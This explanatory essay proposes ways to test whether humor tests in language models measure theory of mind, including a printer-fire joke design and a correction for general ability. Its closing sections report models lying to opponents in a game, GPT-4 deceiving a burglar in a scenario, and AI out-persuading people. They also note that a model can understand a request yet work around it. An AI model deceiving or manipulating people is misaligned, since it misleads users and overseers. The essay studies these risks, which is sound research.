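If a humor test measures theory of mind, models that score higher on it should also tend to do better on other theory-of-mind tests, such as games like Ackerman's and altered false-belief stories. Evidence of such agreement in people is thin, since Aykan and Nalçacı compared their test only with autistic traits. In models, the gap between performance on non-literal language and on perception suggests that no single humor score could represent theory of mind as a whole.

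The agreement must also not come from general ability. Larger and newer models tend to do better at almost everything, including jokes and false beliefs, so their scores will rise together even if the two skills have nothing to do with each other. Researchers can adjust for this with a partial correlation:

(r − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between humor and theory of mind, and a and b are the correlations of each with general ability. Suppose r is 0.7, which looks strong, and a and b are both 0.8. The partial correlation is then (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17. With 20 models, it would have to be about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, and most studies in this field test fewer than 20.

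The most informative test keeps the joke the same, changes only what the listener knows, and checks whether the model's answer changes. General ability can help a model recognize a pun or remember a famous joke, but neither skill explains why it would predict that the same joke will work on one listener and fail on another.

### One joke, two listeners

Such a test could use a small event that no model has read about. On Monday, an office printer catches fire. When a new one arrives on Friday, Priya says to her colleague Sam, "I hope this one is less fired up about the job." In one version of the story, Sam saw the fire. In the other, Sam was away on Monday and hasn't heard about it. The model has to predict whether Sam will get the joke.

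A model could pass by assuming that a listener who knows more always laughs more. The test therefore needs two other jokes:

| What Priya says | Sam saw the fire | Sam hasn't heard |
|---|---|---|
| "I hope this one is less fired up about the job." | Gets it | Misses it |
| The bicycle fell over because it was two-tired. | Gets it | Gets it |
| "Guess who got fired on Monday? The printer. It went up in flames." | Sees it coming | Is surprised |

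Knowing about the fire helps Sam get the remark about the new printer, makes no difference to the bicycle pun and spoils the riddle. If the model gives Sam a 90% chance of getting the printer remark if Sam saw the fire and 30% if not, the difference is 60 points. If its prediction for the bicycle pun also changes by 5 points, the researchers should subtract those points, leaving 55, because the fire has nothing to do with bicycles.

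The model might also have learned that characters who were away don't know what happened. In some versions, Sam should therefore be away but receive a video of the fire, or be in the building but asleep in another room. The story would no longer state what Sam knows, so the model would have to infer it.

The right answers should come from people. Researchers could tell half of a group of volunteers about the fire, then ask everyone to rate how funny all three jokes are. The best model would most closely predict the real differences in ratings between the two halves. Those differences may well be smaller than the table suggests, because some people who hadn't heard about the fire would probably guess that something had happened to the old printer.

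These questions test only whether the model can predict Sam's reaction. Researchers could test whether it acts on that prediction by letting it choose which joke to tell Sam, or whether to mention the fire first. If a model correctly predicts that Sam won't understand the printer remark but makes it anyway, it has the weakness that Riemer and colleagues described.

No one appears to have published this test with a joke. Guo and colleagues came closest, and the models partly passed. The models' ratings of whether Amy wanted to be believed rose when she spoke to an uninformed listener, as people's did. But the listener changed from Cathy, who had sung in the show, to Bob, who had been in a bar, so the listeners differed in more than what they knew. Ackerman changed only what the characters knew, but the players shared facts rather than jokes. In the card-game experiment with GPT-4o as judge,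 Claude had to predict another model's taste rather than its knowledge.

*No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models* describes a related experiment in which Deliens and colleagues asked people whether the recipient of a voicemail would have taken it as ironic. Participants had to judge the message from the recipient's position instead of their own, as a model would have to do with Sam.

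### Inferring, caring and influencing

To act as people intend, an AI system has to infer what they mean, including when they are being ironic. If a frustrated user types "Sure, just delete everything, that'll fix it", an assistant with access to the user's files should not delete them. It should also not assume sarcasm when the user really does want the files gone. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that some models would err toward assuming sarcasm, and the story about the flour suggests that others would take the remark literally. Humor and irony tests can help developers find such mistakes.

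These tests can't show whether a model reliably acts on what people mean, even when doing something else would earn a higher score. A model may understand a request perfectly and still find a way around it. In Ackerman's game, reasoning models often lied to opponents, and the better ones did so mainly when the opponent would otherwise have given the right answer. The rules rewarded this, so it isn't evidence of bad intentions. But the models used the same ability to decide when to inform a teammate and when to deceive an opponent.

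Keller and Eisenmann also connect theory of mind to deception, since a system has to understand that people can hold false beliefs in order to mislead them on purpose. They cite Hagendorff (2024), who found that GPT-4 could deceive a burglar in a written scenario. Most people would approve of deceiving a burglar, but a dishonest system would use the same skill. Better theory of mind therefore makes an assistant with good aims more useful and one with bad aims more dangerous.

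Influence over people also needs its own tests, because a system that can't tell a good joke can still influence an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Persuasion doesn't require everything that comedy does. A joke often fails if the listener has heard it before, but a good argument can work on people who already know it. A persuader can also use the same argument on thousands of people without any of them noticing the repetition. An argument can persuade many people without being tailored to any of them, so success at persuasion doesn't prove theory of mind either.

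The comparison between jokes and persuasion is indirect, because different researchers tested different models on different audiences. It would be better to have the same models write jokes and fundraising appeals for the same people, then check whether the models that got more laughs also raised more money.
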